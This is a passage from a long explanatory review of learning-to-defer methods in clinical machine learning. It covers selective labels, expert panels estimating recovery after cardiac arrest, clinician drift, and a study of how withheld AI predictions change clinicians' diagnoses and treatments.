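When clinicians have time for only some patients, this distortion can also change who gets deferred. In the earlier ECG example, clinicians found 42 cases among 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs and 225 among 1,000 with abnormal ones. Since the risk is below 50% in both groups, the model's best guess is always "no disease". If clinicians test deferred patients as they did before, deferral has the following benefit:

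| ECG | Errors prevented per 100, judged on tested patients | Errors prevented per 100, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking | 31 | 4.2 |
| Abnormal | 25 | 22.5 |

If clinicians had time for only 1,000 of these 2,000 patients, a rule trained on tested patients would send them the patients with normal-looking ECGs. They would find 42 cases, compared with 225 if they saw the patients with abnormal ECGs instead.

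*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests that developers could base deferral on the selection itself. The earlier rule of deferring when the observation probability is low would do this without estimating the clinician's accuracy, but developers would no longer be checking whether the clinician would do better than the algorithm.

Leitão and colleagues list other possible remedies, including imputing labels from expert agreement and scoring actions by their observed consequences instead of by labels. In fraud detection, their main example, a declined purchase brings in nothing whether or not it was fraudulent, so its value is known. Scoring by consequences doesn't carry over well to medicine, because an ill patient who goes untested can come to harm even if nobody records it.

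They also suggest comparing decision-makers by how many cases they flag and how many of the cases they clear turn out badly. The second measure requires outcomes for cleared cases, which are known in fraud detection but missing in the running example for patients whom clinicians cleared without a test.

### When the result of every option is known

The comparison is much easier when a laboratory can show how each option would have turned out. Doctors treating a urinary tract infection must choose an antibiotic days before the laboratory reports which drugs work against the bacteria. The report covers several drugs, including ones the patient never took. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used such reports to compare algorithms with doctors.

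Suppose a doctor prescribed drug A, and the laboratory found the bacteria resistant to A but not to B. We can then tell that the doctor's choice was wrong and that an algorithm choosing B would have been right, regardless of which drug the patient took.

The researchers had two goals, because broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work but encourage resistance when doctors overuse them. One of their methods gives each drug a score:

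score = ω × (chance that the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if narrow-spectrum, 0 if broad-spectrum)

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much curing this patient matters relative to limiting resistance. If a narrow drug has an 80% chance of working and a broad one 95%, the algorithm picks the narrow drug as long as ω is below about 0.87. By varying ω, the researchers produced a set of policies for clinicians to choose from. All three of their methods yielded policies that did better than the doctors on both goals. They also trained a version that defers to doctors in cases where doctors usually choose well.

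This is good evidence that a deferral rule can learn from real clinicians' decisions when the outcomes are complete, although few other medical decisions come with a comparable laboratory test. The evidence leaves out patients whose doctors sent no sample to the laboratory, and a drug that works against bacteria in a dish doesn't guarantee recovery.

### Adding uncertainty to learned deferral

A learned deferral rule can also use the signs of uncertainty described earlier. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained an ensemble of 50 neural networks for each of four diagnostic tasks. Another network received all 50 predictions and two measures of their uncertainty, then either made a diagnosis or deferred. The researchers compared this with a standard learned rule without information about uncertainty.

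Both methods were adjusted to have the same F1 score on the patients who were not deferred. This score combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

| Diagnosis | F1 score | Deferred, standard rule | Deferred, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge summaries | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any additional disease, from hospital records | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
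| Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

All 50 networks agreed on the diagnosis for every X-ray patient, and some of those diagnoses were wrong. Deferring only the patients on whom the networks disagreed would therefore have deferred no one. The further network could still use small differences between the predicted probabilities.

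For collapsed lungs, the standard rule detected only 42% of cases among the patients it kept. An ordinary F1 score cannot exceed 0.59 at that sensitivity, so the reported F1 score of 0.84 may measure how well the system recognised patients without the disease. The comparison for fluid around the lung is more convincing, because both methods detected 97% to 98% of cases.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with clinicians. They had no human diagnoses to train on, so they assumed a constant penalty for deferral, as in Chow's rule. Their overall score also assumed that clinicians diagnose every deferred patient correctly.

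That assumption affects which method is better. For fluid around the lung, both methods correctly classified 96% of the patients they kept. If clinicians made no mistakes, the standard rule would lead to about 1.2 errors per 100 patients and the new one to about 2.6, because the new one keeps more patients. If clinicians misjudged 10% of deferred patients, the standard rule would lead to about 8.1 errors and the new one to about 6.2. The new method leads to fewer errors only if clinicians would misjudge more than 4% of the extra patients it keeps.

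### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) asked whether physicians know anything useful that an algorithm could not learn from the record. They looked for groups of patients whom no algorithm of a chosen kind could tell apart, then checked whether physicians could.

Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f in the chosen class satisfies

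|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the set of features, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures how much a model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome within the group. If the physicians' decisions have a clearly larger covariance with the outcome, those decisions contain information these models cannot extract.

The study covered 3,617 patients who came to one of three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score uses nine patient features, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home. An adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

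On average, the physicians did no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who had an adverse outcome, and sent home 24% of those who did not. If they had admitted only patients who scored 2 or more, they would have admitted 98% of those who had an adverse outcome and sent home 33% of those who did not.

The researchers then sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could find no further differences. Among 724 patients held back for testing, physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups, so the physicians appear to have noticed something those models could not detect. However, adding their decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement. More complex models might also have found some of what the physicians noticed.

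For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or defer to physicians, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy deferred in a single group and automated 86% of all decisions. It caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes and reduced admissions among patients without adverse outcomes from 77.0% to 53.6%. But guidelines call for at least 99% sensitivity, and the researchers warn that this policy may be unsuitable for real use. They also compared the policies and reported their results on the same 724 patients, so the results for the policies that performed best are probably too optimistic.

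Selective labels were a smaller problem here than in the running example. The hospitals could see whether patients they had sent home came back, and a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure. Some bias may remain, because a patient who bled at home but neither died nor returned would count as having done well.

The same statistical test would be ideal for the 1,000 patients in the running example, since their records are identical and no algorithm can distinguish them. The decision to examine would be whether clinicians tested each patient for the disease. If 10% of tested patients and 3% of untested patients were ill, the covariance between testing and disease would be 0.017, so clinicians would know something useful. If 10% of untested patients were also ill, the covariance would be zero. In the group with frail patients, it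 is −0.022 because clinicians tested the patients at lower risk. But calculating any of these covariances requires the outcomes of the untested patients.

### Too few expert decisions

Even with complete outcomes, developers may not know what a clinician would have decided. Leitão and colleagues note that learning to defer needs a human judgement for every training case. In fraud detection, analysts might review only the hardest 5% or so of purchases. Developers can predict the missing judgements from the recorded ones, but these predictions are unreliable when analysts saw only unusual cases. For the same reason, a hospital that already defers uncertain cases cannot easily use its own data to update its deferral rule.

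Medical records show whether a doctor ordered a test, but a missing test does not mean that the doctor judged the patient healthy. The patient may have refused it or been too frail for it.

When few patients have a recorded human judgement, one solution is to train the prediction model and the deferral rule in stages. Charusaie and colleagues show that staged training can fit the prediction model on all patients with known outcomes, and only the deferral rule on the few who also have a human judgement. Joint training can use only those few patients, so staged training may do better in this situation despite its other weaknesses.

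Developers can also choose which judgements to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for training a system that can defer to several experts. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random, and is more likely to collect that expert's answer when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about the case. Answers that it was unlikely to collect count for more in training, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries.

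The method reduces the number of questions experts must answer, but it assumes that developers already know every true outcome. Its guarantee on that number also assumes that at least one expert is right about each case. Either assumption may fail for untested patients.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting closer to selective labels. The system learns while in use, and it receives a label only after it defers a case and an expert reaches that case in the queue. If it stops deferring one kind of case, it gets no more labels for that kind and cannot detect its errors there. Deferral alone may not solve this in a hospital, because the clinician who receives the case can still decide not to order the test.

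### Clinicians whose skill changes

A deferral rule can also become outdated because clinicians' accuracy changes, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues allow the clinician's accuracy to change over time. Their system defers when the clinician's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a working session, while the other uses a network that also receives the clinician's recent record of right and wrong answers.

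The researchers tested two new versions of a deferral rule on chest X-rays, using a simulated radiologist who became less accurate over each working day and partly recovered after breaks. The average AUROC of the whole system rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to 0.837 and 0.836 with the new versions. The researchers had exaggerated the changes in the radiologist's accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real clinic could be much smaller.

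They also used real answers from three people who had labelled small photographs of animals and vehicles. The version with the recent record improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain could have been due to chance. In simulations based on the same three people, most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changed over time. Feedback about recent answers added at most 0.36 points when accuracy followed that pattern, and more when it dropped unexpectedly.

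The system gets feedback on a clinician's performance only from deferred cases. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a clinician has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check. This check can mislead when labels are selective. A tired clinician who orders fewer tests may miss more disease, but the missed cases are not recorded as errors, so nothing in the data would prompt the system to stop deferring to that clinician.

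## Using expert judgement where no outcome exists

Learning to defer requires true outcomes, which do not exist for comatose patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy. Specialists can estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. Developers can use these estimates as labels, combine them with real outcomes during training, or build a model that predicts the specialists' judgement instead of the patient's recovery.

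### A panel in place of an outcome

The expert estimates in the ten-model experiment came from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 stayed unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died before anyone could learn whether they would recover. The paper describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), but doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological outlook in only 867 cases. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them in the WLST group because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis.

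The panel had 38 specialists from several countries. Each met at least two of three criteria: treating more than 150 patients after cardiac arrest, publishing more than three recent papers on the care of such patients, and helping to lead a large trial. They joined video calls in groups of three or four, saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and could ask for details from the record.

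Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven levels: zero, up to 1%, up to 5%, up to 10%, up to 25%, up to 50%, and above 50%. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates, about three per patient.

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | All experts at or above it | Experts split |
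|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 47.9% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 4.9% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 12.9% |

The paper emphasises that at least one expert saw a 1% or greater chance of recovery in 63.8% of cases. That figure depends partly on the size of the panel, because adding experts makes it more likely that at least one will give an estimate that high. The median estimate was below 1%. Experts appear to agree more at higher thresholds because most of their estimates fall below those thresholds. Of the 203 cases where at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more, all the experts did so in only 18.

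Developers who use these ratings as labels have to choose a number for each level and a way to combine the experts' ratings. Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each range, so "up to 10%" became 10%. Averaging can produce a label that no expert would defend. If one expert gives a patient no chance because of a brain scan, and another gives 25% because sedatives might explain the lack of response, the average is 12.5%.

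The researchers checked the ratings in two ways. They showed experts 34 cases a second time, at least a year later, and the median change was zero levels. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. Experts rated every one above 25%, and the median rating was above 50%.

The second check was fairly easy because the experts saw information up to the patient's discharge from hospital. It shows that they can recognise patients who are doing well, but not whether patients they rate at 1% would recover 1% of the time. Checking that would require hundreds of patients who received such ratings and whose treatment continued. For the 1,431 unobserved cases, the experts also knew that the patient had died, which may have lowered their estimates.

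Even so, the panel can narrow the range of possible recovery rates. Without any assumption about the 1,431 patients, the share of the whole cohort who could have recovered ranges from 26% to 86%. If developers accept only the panel's unanimous judgements that recovery was very unlikely, the upper end falls to about 64%, which still leaves a wide range.

### Comparable patients whose treatment continued

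Another way to estimate the missing recoveries is to look at hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors withdrew treatment for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. They compared these patients with 1,220 others from a Korean registry and an Italian study, where doctors seldom or never withdrew treatment.

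The researchers estimated each patient's probability of WLST from features such as age, initial heart rhythm and the time until circulation returned. They then paired WLST patients with controls who had a similar probability and the same number of unfavourable signs. These signs are defined in European guidelines and include certain findings on brain scans. The guidelines treat two or more as predicting a poor outcome. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities after six months.

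No patient with two or more signs had a good outcome, including the 133 Korean and 69 Italian matched controls in that group. Among matched patients with any number of signs, 18% of the Korean controls and 26% of the Italian controls had a good outcome. Only one of the matched patients who had life-sustaining therapy withdrawn had one.

All the recoveries were therefore among controls without two recorded signs. Of these controls, 55 of 148 (37%) recovered in the Korean comparison and 43 of 94 (46%) in the Italian one. Some had too few examinations for doctors to find two signs, so the group does not consist only of patients with a better outlook.

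The researchers also reweighted the controls to resemble the full WLST group and estimated that 17% to 18% of WLST patients would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. The abstract reports this as up to 18% of patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the researchers calculated it for all WLST patients.

For patients with two or more signs, none of the 202 matched controls had a good outcome, so the formula for groups without any recoveries gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for the chance of a good outcome. Using all 413 controls with two or more signs, matched or not, lowers the limit to 0.7%. However, 15% of the matched Korean controls and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability. Some of them may have been conscious, which the panel would have counted as recovery.

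These estimates depend on the controls being comparable. The researchers found matches for only 60% of WLST patients in the Korean data and 33% in the Italian data, and few controls resembled the patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn. Unrecorded differences in severity could make the estimate of 17% to 18% too high. The estimate could also be too low, because doctors who continue treatment may still provide less intensive care when they expect a poor outcome.

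Results from the matched cohort suggest that more than one in six WLST patients would have become independent had treatment continued. The panel was less hopeful. In 86% of its cases, every expert put the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive below 10%. This does not prove the panel was too pessimistic, because the patients differed. In the panel study, half the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and deaths from organ failure came even sooner, at a median of 15 hours. In the matched cohort, the median time to withdrawal was 143 hours, so its patients had already survived longer.

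### Training on outcomes and estimates together

Using expert estimates as ordinary labels treats an opinion about one patient as equivalent to an observed recovery in another. Shen and colleagues kept the two separate. They trained a neural network to minimise

L = L(observed) + λ × L(unobserved)

For an observed case, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient recovered, a prediction of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss and a prediction of 10% adds 2.3. The researchers could also make each patient who did not recover count ω times. They expected this to make the model better at recognising patients with a poor outlook, who probably resemble many of the unobserved cases.

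For an unobserved case, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the average expert estimate. When λ is zero, the expert estimates have no effect on the model, and increasing λ moves its predictions closer to those estimates.

The researchers also scored the two kinds of patient separately. For the 1,068 observed cases, they used the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). A perfect model has a Brier score of 0, while predicting 68% for everyone, the share of observed patients who recovered, would give about 0.22. For the 1,429 unobserved cases, they measured the average gap between the prediction and the experts' average. They calculated every score on patients left out of training.

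| Neural network | AUROC, observed | Brier score, observed | Gap from experts, unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert estimates (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

These models had similar AUROCs, but their predicted probabilities were very different. Without expert estimates, the network's predictions for unobserved patients differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, mostly because the network's predictions were much higher. Strong use of the estimates reduced the gap to about 5 points but made the probabilities for observed patients very inaccurate. The resulting Brier score of 0.407 is about what a model would get by giving every observed patient a 25% chance of recovery. Even the model that made moderate use of the estimates scored slightly worse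 than one that predicted 68% for every observed patient.

This change came partly from the expert estimates and partly from ω, which the researchers increased at the same time. At ω = 32, the 342 observed patients who did not recover count as 10,944, compared with 726 who did, so the network learns as if only about 6% of patients recovered. Shen and colleagues tested 42 combinations of ω and λ and found that raising either one generally brought predictions closer to the experts' estimates but worsened the Brier score.

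Part of the conflict may come from the model's limited inputs. The model used nine features from early in the hospital stay, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts also had brain scans and EEGs. If two patients have the same nine features, the model must give them the same probability, even if one recovered and the experts saw no hope for the other. Better inputs might reduce this conflict, and the researchers suggest adding EEG data.

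The gap between a model's predictions and the experts' is also a poor measure of whether the model has learned their judgement. Shen and colleagues trained three other kinds of model, and each came closer to the experts' average when every unobserved case was labelled as non-recovery than when it was trained on that average. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the gap was 0.140 with the non-recovery labels and 0.164 with the experts' average.

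Most expert estimates were near zero, so a model can score well by predicting a low chance for every unobserved patient. This would erase differences between patients that matter for their care. The network that relied heavily on expert estimates shifted toward this, giving much lower predictions even to the 225 patients whom every expert had rated above 1%. Moderate use of the estimates kept the groups more distinct.

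A hospital would therefore have to look at both scores and the predictions for each group before choosing λ. But the second score measures only agreement with the experts. Shen and colleagues do not claim that a smaller gap brings a prediction closer to the patient's true chance of recovery.

### Learning only from consistent decisions

Few hospitals can assemble a panel of specialists for 1,000 hours. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the decisions clinicians have already made, but only for kinds of patient they nearly always treat the same way. Developers first use the records to estimate the probability that each patient's outcome is observed. If an outcome is unobserved and this probability is below a small cut-off ε, they use the clinicians' judgement as the label. They keep the real outcomes for all observed cases and leave out the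 remaining unobserved cases.

Suppose doctors continued treatment for only 2 of 100 comatose patients with similar findings. With ε at 5%, developers would label the other 98 as non-recovery. If doctors had continued treatment for 40 of the 100, developers would add no labels for the other 60, because the decisions were not consistent enough. They could then weight the 40 observed cases to represent the other 60. Weighting alone fails for groups with almost no observed outcomes, which are the groups the added labels cover.

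The researchers tested this on records of 47,305 children from calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports had data on whether authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. With ε at 5%, adding labels made little difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that workers almost always rejected.

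The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently rejected many more calls, all of them harmless. A model trained only on investigated calls gave many of these calls high risk estimates, and the added labels corrected this. Testing on investigated calls alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers made the confident rejections correct by design, so the experiment shows what the method can do when consistent decisions are right but doesn't measure how often they are right.

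Developers can use the same comparison as a warning by training one model to predict clinicians' decisions and another to predict outcomes, then looking at patients for whom clinicians almost always made the same decision. If doctors nearly always withdrew treatment from a group but the outcome model predicts a good chance of recovery, either the doctors or the model must be wrong. Which one is wrong cannot be determined from the records, so the algorithm should defer to a human for these patients.

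Schoeffer and colleagues did something similar in some of their ten models, using the panel's estimates only when all three experts agreed. The panel's agreement is better evidence than consistent past decisions, because the experts judged each case independently and were asked about recovery. A decision to withdraw treatment can also reflect what a family wants. Doctors and relatives may reasonably choose withdrawal when recovery is possible but the patient would not have accepted the likely disability. Labelling all such patients as non-recovery would treat a choice based on values as a prediction that the patient would not recover.

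### Predicting whether experts would disagree

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers build systems to predict expert judgements, which avoids the need to label recovery. They add that a system could estimate its uncertainty from whether experts reached a consensus on similar cases, which could help a clinician decide when to seek a second opinion. They do not test this design idea, but the panel data show how it could work.

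Developers could label each of the 1,431 reviewed patients 1 if the experts split at the 1% threshold (686 patients) and 0 if they agreed (745 patients). A model trained on these labels would estimate the chance that experts would split over a new patient. Unlike recovery, this label is available for every reviewed patient, including those who died after WLST. Developers could therefore hold back some cases and measure the model's AUROC and calibration on them. A useful model would have to be clearly more accurate than always predicting agreement, which would be right 52% of the time.

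A model trained on the experts' average rating could not identify the patients they disagree about. Suppose three experts all rate one patient's risk at 5%, while their ratings for another are 0%, 5% and 10%. The average is 5% for both. At a threshold of 1%, all three experts place the first patient above it, but one places the second patient below it, so a second opinion might change the decision for the second patient.

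With only three experts per case, some agreement will be due to chance. If one in five qualified experts would put a patient's chance at 1% or more, three randomly chosen experts would all put it below 1% about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The records would then show a consensus that a larger panel would not have reached. Developers could partly avoid this by predicting the share of experts on each side of the threshold instead of whether three particular experts would disagree.

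A single second opinion can also, by chance, miss disagreement among experts. If a share q of experts would put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, two independent experts disagree about this with probability 2q(1 − q). When q is one third, this probability is 44%, so the second expert would agree with the first more often than not. Two matching opinions might reassure a doctor even though a third of specialists would see a chance of recovery. The system should therefore show the predicted split among experts along with the request for a second opinion.

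Who gives that opinion also matters. In the panel study, experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. The insiders may have shared the hospital's habits, or the outside experts may have been less certain because they knew the hospital less well. Either way, asking a colleague on the same ward is less likely to reveal a disagreement than asking a specialist at another hospital.

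If the experts disagree, treatment can usually continue while doctors gather more information. European guidelines recommend observing and re-examining patients whose prognosis is unclear. Deferral is useful here if it prevents an early decision, even when no clinician can immediately estimate the prognosis better than the model.

Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest a signal that needs no panel: how much a patient's prediction changes with arbitrary choices in building the model. A hospital could train several models, as in the ten-model experiment, and defer to a human on patients whose predictions differ widely. Developers would have to decide which models to include, and leaving out an unusual but defensible one could hide a disagreement.

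### When experts agree and are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that experts can agree and still be wrong. This risk is serious after cardiac arrest, where self-fulfilling prophecies can mislead specialists as well as models. The panel study acknowledges that its experts learned their skills without the feedback needed to correct such errors.

The experts' confidence does little to identify these mistakes. The median expert was "very confident" both when the panel agreed and when it split, although somewhat less so when it split. The 518 patients whom every expert gave less than a 1% chance of recovery could therefore include a group with a much better chance. If the true average chance across all 518 were 5%, about 26 would have recovered, compared with about 5 if it were 1%.

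When developers use expert estimates as labels, the model learns any mistake the experts share. Testing it against more estimates from the same experts would score that mistake as correct.

Adding the expert estimates as a separate term in the loss, weighted by λ, gives some protection against errors in them. Developers can lower λ so that real outcomes have more influence on predictions for patients who resemble the observed cases. The protection is weakest where it is most needed, for patients unlike any observed case, because a flexible model has nothing else to learn from there and will tend to follow the experts even when λ is small.

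This objection applies most strongly to learning from consistent past decisions, because that method accepts human judgement where there are almost no outcomes to contradict it. In the earlier example, doctors always withdrew treatment from 100 similar patients, 10 of whom would otherwise have woken. The method would label all 100 as non-recovery. The paper proposing it assumes that consistency usually reflects expertise, and leaves shared misconceptions or biases to future work.

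A model that predicts expert disagreement can be accurate even if the experts are wrong, because it does not predict recovery. But it can still lead to the same harm if a hospital treats predicted agreement as proof that the prognosis is correct. For those 100 patients, the model would correctly predict that experts agree, nobody would request a second opinion, and doctors would keep withdrawing treatment.

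A safer rule would defer to a doctor when experts are predicted to disagree, but would not automate a decision just because they are predicted to agree. The system could show the doctor that experts unanimously gave similar patients less than a 1% chance of recovery, along with how many similar patients had continued treatment and what happened to them. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that users need to know how the predicted quantity differs from the one they care about. Without that knowledge, a doctor might take a prediction that experts would agree to mean that the patient cannot recover.

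Only evidence from outside the experts' shared experience can show that their consensus is wrong. The matched cohort provides some, and in it no patients with two or more unfavourable signs had a good outcome. Researchers could check how many of the panel's 518 unanimous cases had at least two of those signs. The pessimistic prognosis in those cases would be supported by evidence from patients whose treatment continued. In the remaining cases it would rest mainly on the experts' opinion, and more than a third of the matched controls without two recorded signs had a good outcome.

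## Whether clinicians do better on deferred cases

Deferring to a clinician does not supply the missing outcomes. The clinician has often learned from the same hospital's patients, and doesn't know what would have happened to those who weren't tested or whose treatment was stopped. Deferral therefore helps only if the clinician has information about the patient that the algorithm lacks, or can do something other than make an immediate yes-or-no decision.

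### What a clinician can add

A model can use only what is in the medical record, but a clinician can also notice what the record leaves out. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, and one commented that medical records are often incomplete or out of date. In the earlier example of untested frail patients, frailty was linked to the disease but missing from the record, and a clinician would notice it on meeting the patient.

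Clinicians can also postpone the decision until they know more. In the running example, the records are consistent with any risk from 4% to 64%, a range too wide to justify either treating or not treating, but a test would settle whether to treat this patient. If the test has to wait, the clinician can take a step that is easy to reverse, such as keeping the patient in hospital overnight or starting a drug that they can stop two days later.

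Some decisions depend on what the patient would have wanted. A family can tell a doctor whether a comatose relative would have accepted life with severe disability, which no amount of outcome data would reveal.

LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians who would be responsible if a drug prescribed by an AI system seriously harmed a patient. In all four scenarios, clinicians held organisations, such as the developer and the health system, more responsible than the individual doctor and patient. The gap was smallest when the system had low confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who then agreed with it. Clinicians therefore seem willing to take on some responsibility for a deferred decision if they know how uncertain it is. But many of their written comments expressed fear of being blamed for the system's mistakes.

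### Mistakes that clinicians never see

The main argument against deferral is that clinicians may have learned from misleading experience. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens after cardiac arrest. Suppose doctors continue treating 100 comatose patients because they expect them to recover, but 20 do badly. The doctors see all 20 mistakes and often find them distressing, because some of these patients survive in a condition the patients would never have accepted. Suppose the doctors also withdraw treatment from another 100 patients whom they expect not to recover, although 5 would have woken with continued treatment. All 100 die, so the doctors never learn that they were wrong about those 5.

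Experience therefore makes doctors more pessimistic. Occasionally a patient with a poor prognosis recovers because treatment continued, and this makes doctors more careful about withdrawing it, at least for a while.

The tests that doctors use have the same problem. One checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve. Most studies report that it very rarely gives a bad result for a patient who would have a good outcome, but Mertens and colleagues cite a study that tried to adjust for withdrawal of treatment and put the rate at 7.7%. They also cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of prognosis reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. In the others, a bad test result could have led doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death would then have counted as evidence that the test was accurate.

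Deferral returns the patient to the doctors whose earlier decisions left the outcomes unobserved, and they may well make the same decision again, even when they know more than the algorithm does. For example, a clinician who sees that a patient is frail may decide not to test for that reason, as colleagues did before, without having learned that frail patients have the disease more often.

### Which decisions suit deferral

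The case for deferral is strongest when a clinician can learn something useful before deciding and when a mistake would soon be discovered. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a patient's chest pain can repeat the electrocardiogram and blood tests a few hours later. Laboratory results will usually show within days if a doctor has chosen the wrong antibiotic for a urinary infection.

The argument that clinicians do no better is strongest when the usual decision is final and nobody can find out whether it was wrong. Withdrawing life support is the clearest example. Sending an untested patient home without follow-up is another, because the doctor may never hear if the patient later becomes ill.

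Whether deferral helps a patient can depend on what the clinician does next. If the algorithm defers on a comatose patient, the doctors gain time and information by continuing treatment and examining the patient again in three days, but deferral changes nothing if they withdraw treatment that afternoon. A hospital could therefore combine deferral with a default action, such as continuing treatment until a second examination, instead of only returning the decision to the doctors.

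Without such a default, deferral can leave patients worse off than they were before the hospital had a model if clinicians decide deferred cases differently than they would have without the model.

### When clinicians know that a prediction is missing

Most evaluations of deferral rely on that assumption. Researchers collect decisions that clinicians made without AI, then calculate what would have happened if the algorithm had left some of those cases to them. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

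The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine, with a median of five years in practice. The clinicians had to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, and a patient may have more than one of these or none. The usual treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The researchers adapted 45 cases from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

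Each clinician judged nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could choose mostly wrong predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, of which only about one in ten was correct.

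The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions with withheld or mostly wrong predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

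Clinicians made clearly worse treatment decisions when they saw wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. This increase was statistically significant, although the 95% intervals were wide (31–53% and 22–42%). Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this condition.

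So the assumption failed for missed treatments. The evidence is weaker for diagnosis, the preregistered main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. Still, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than they did without AI, as expected if the message made them less inclined to diagnose a disease.

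The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but they may not have fully understood or remembered. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses, which would not happen with a system that makes only one prediction per patient.

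The effect seemed to depend on experience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who reported never having used them in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used them, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. The study was too small to test this difference properly. The clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often male, and fewer of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference. Length of training does not explain the rise in missed treatments, which was about the same for physicians (11 points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

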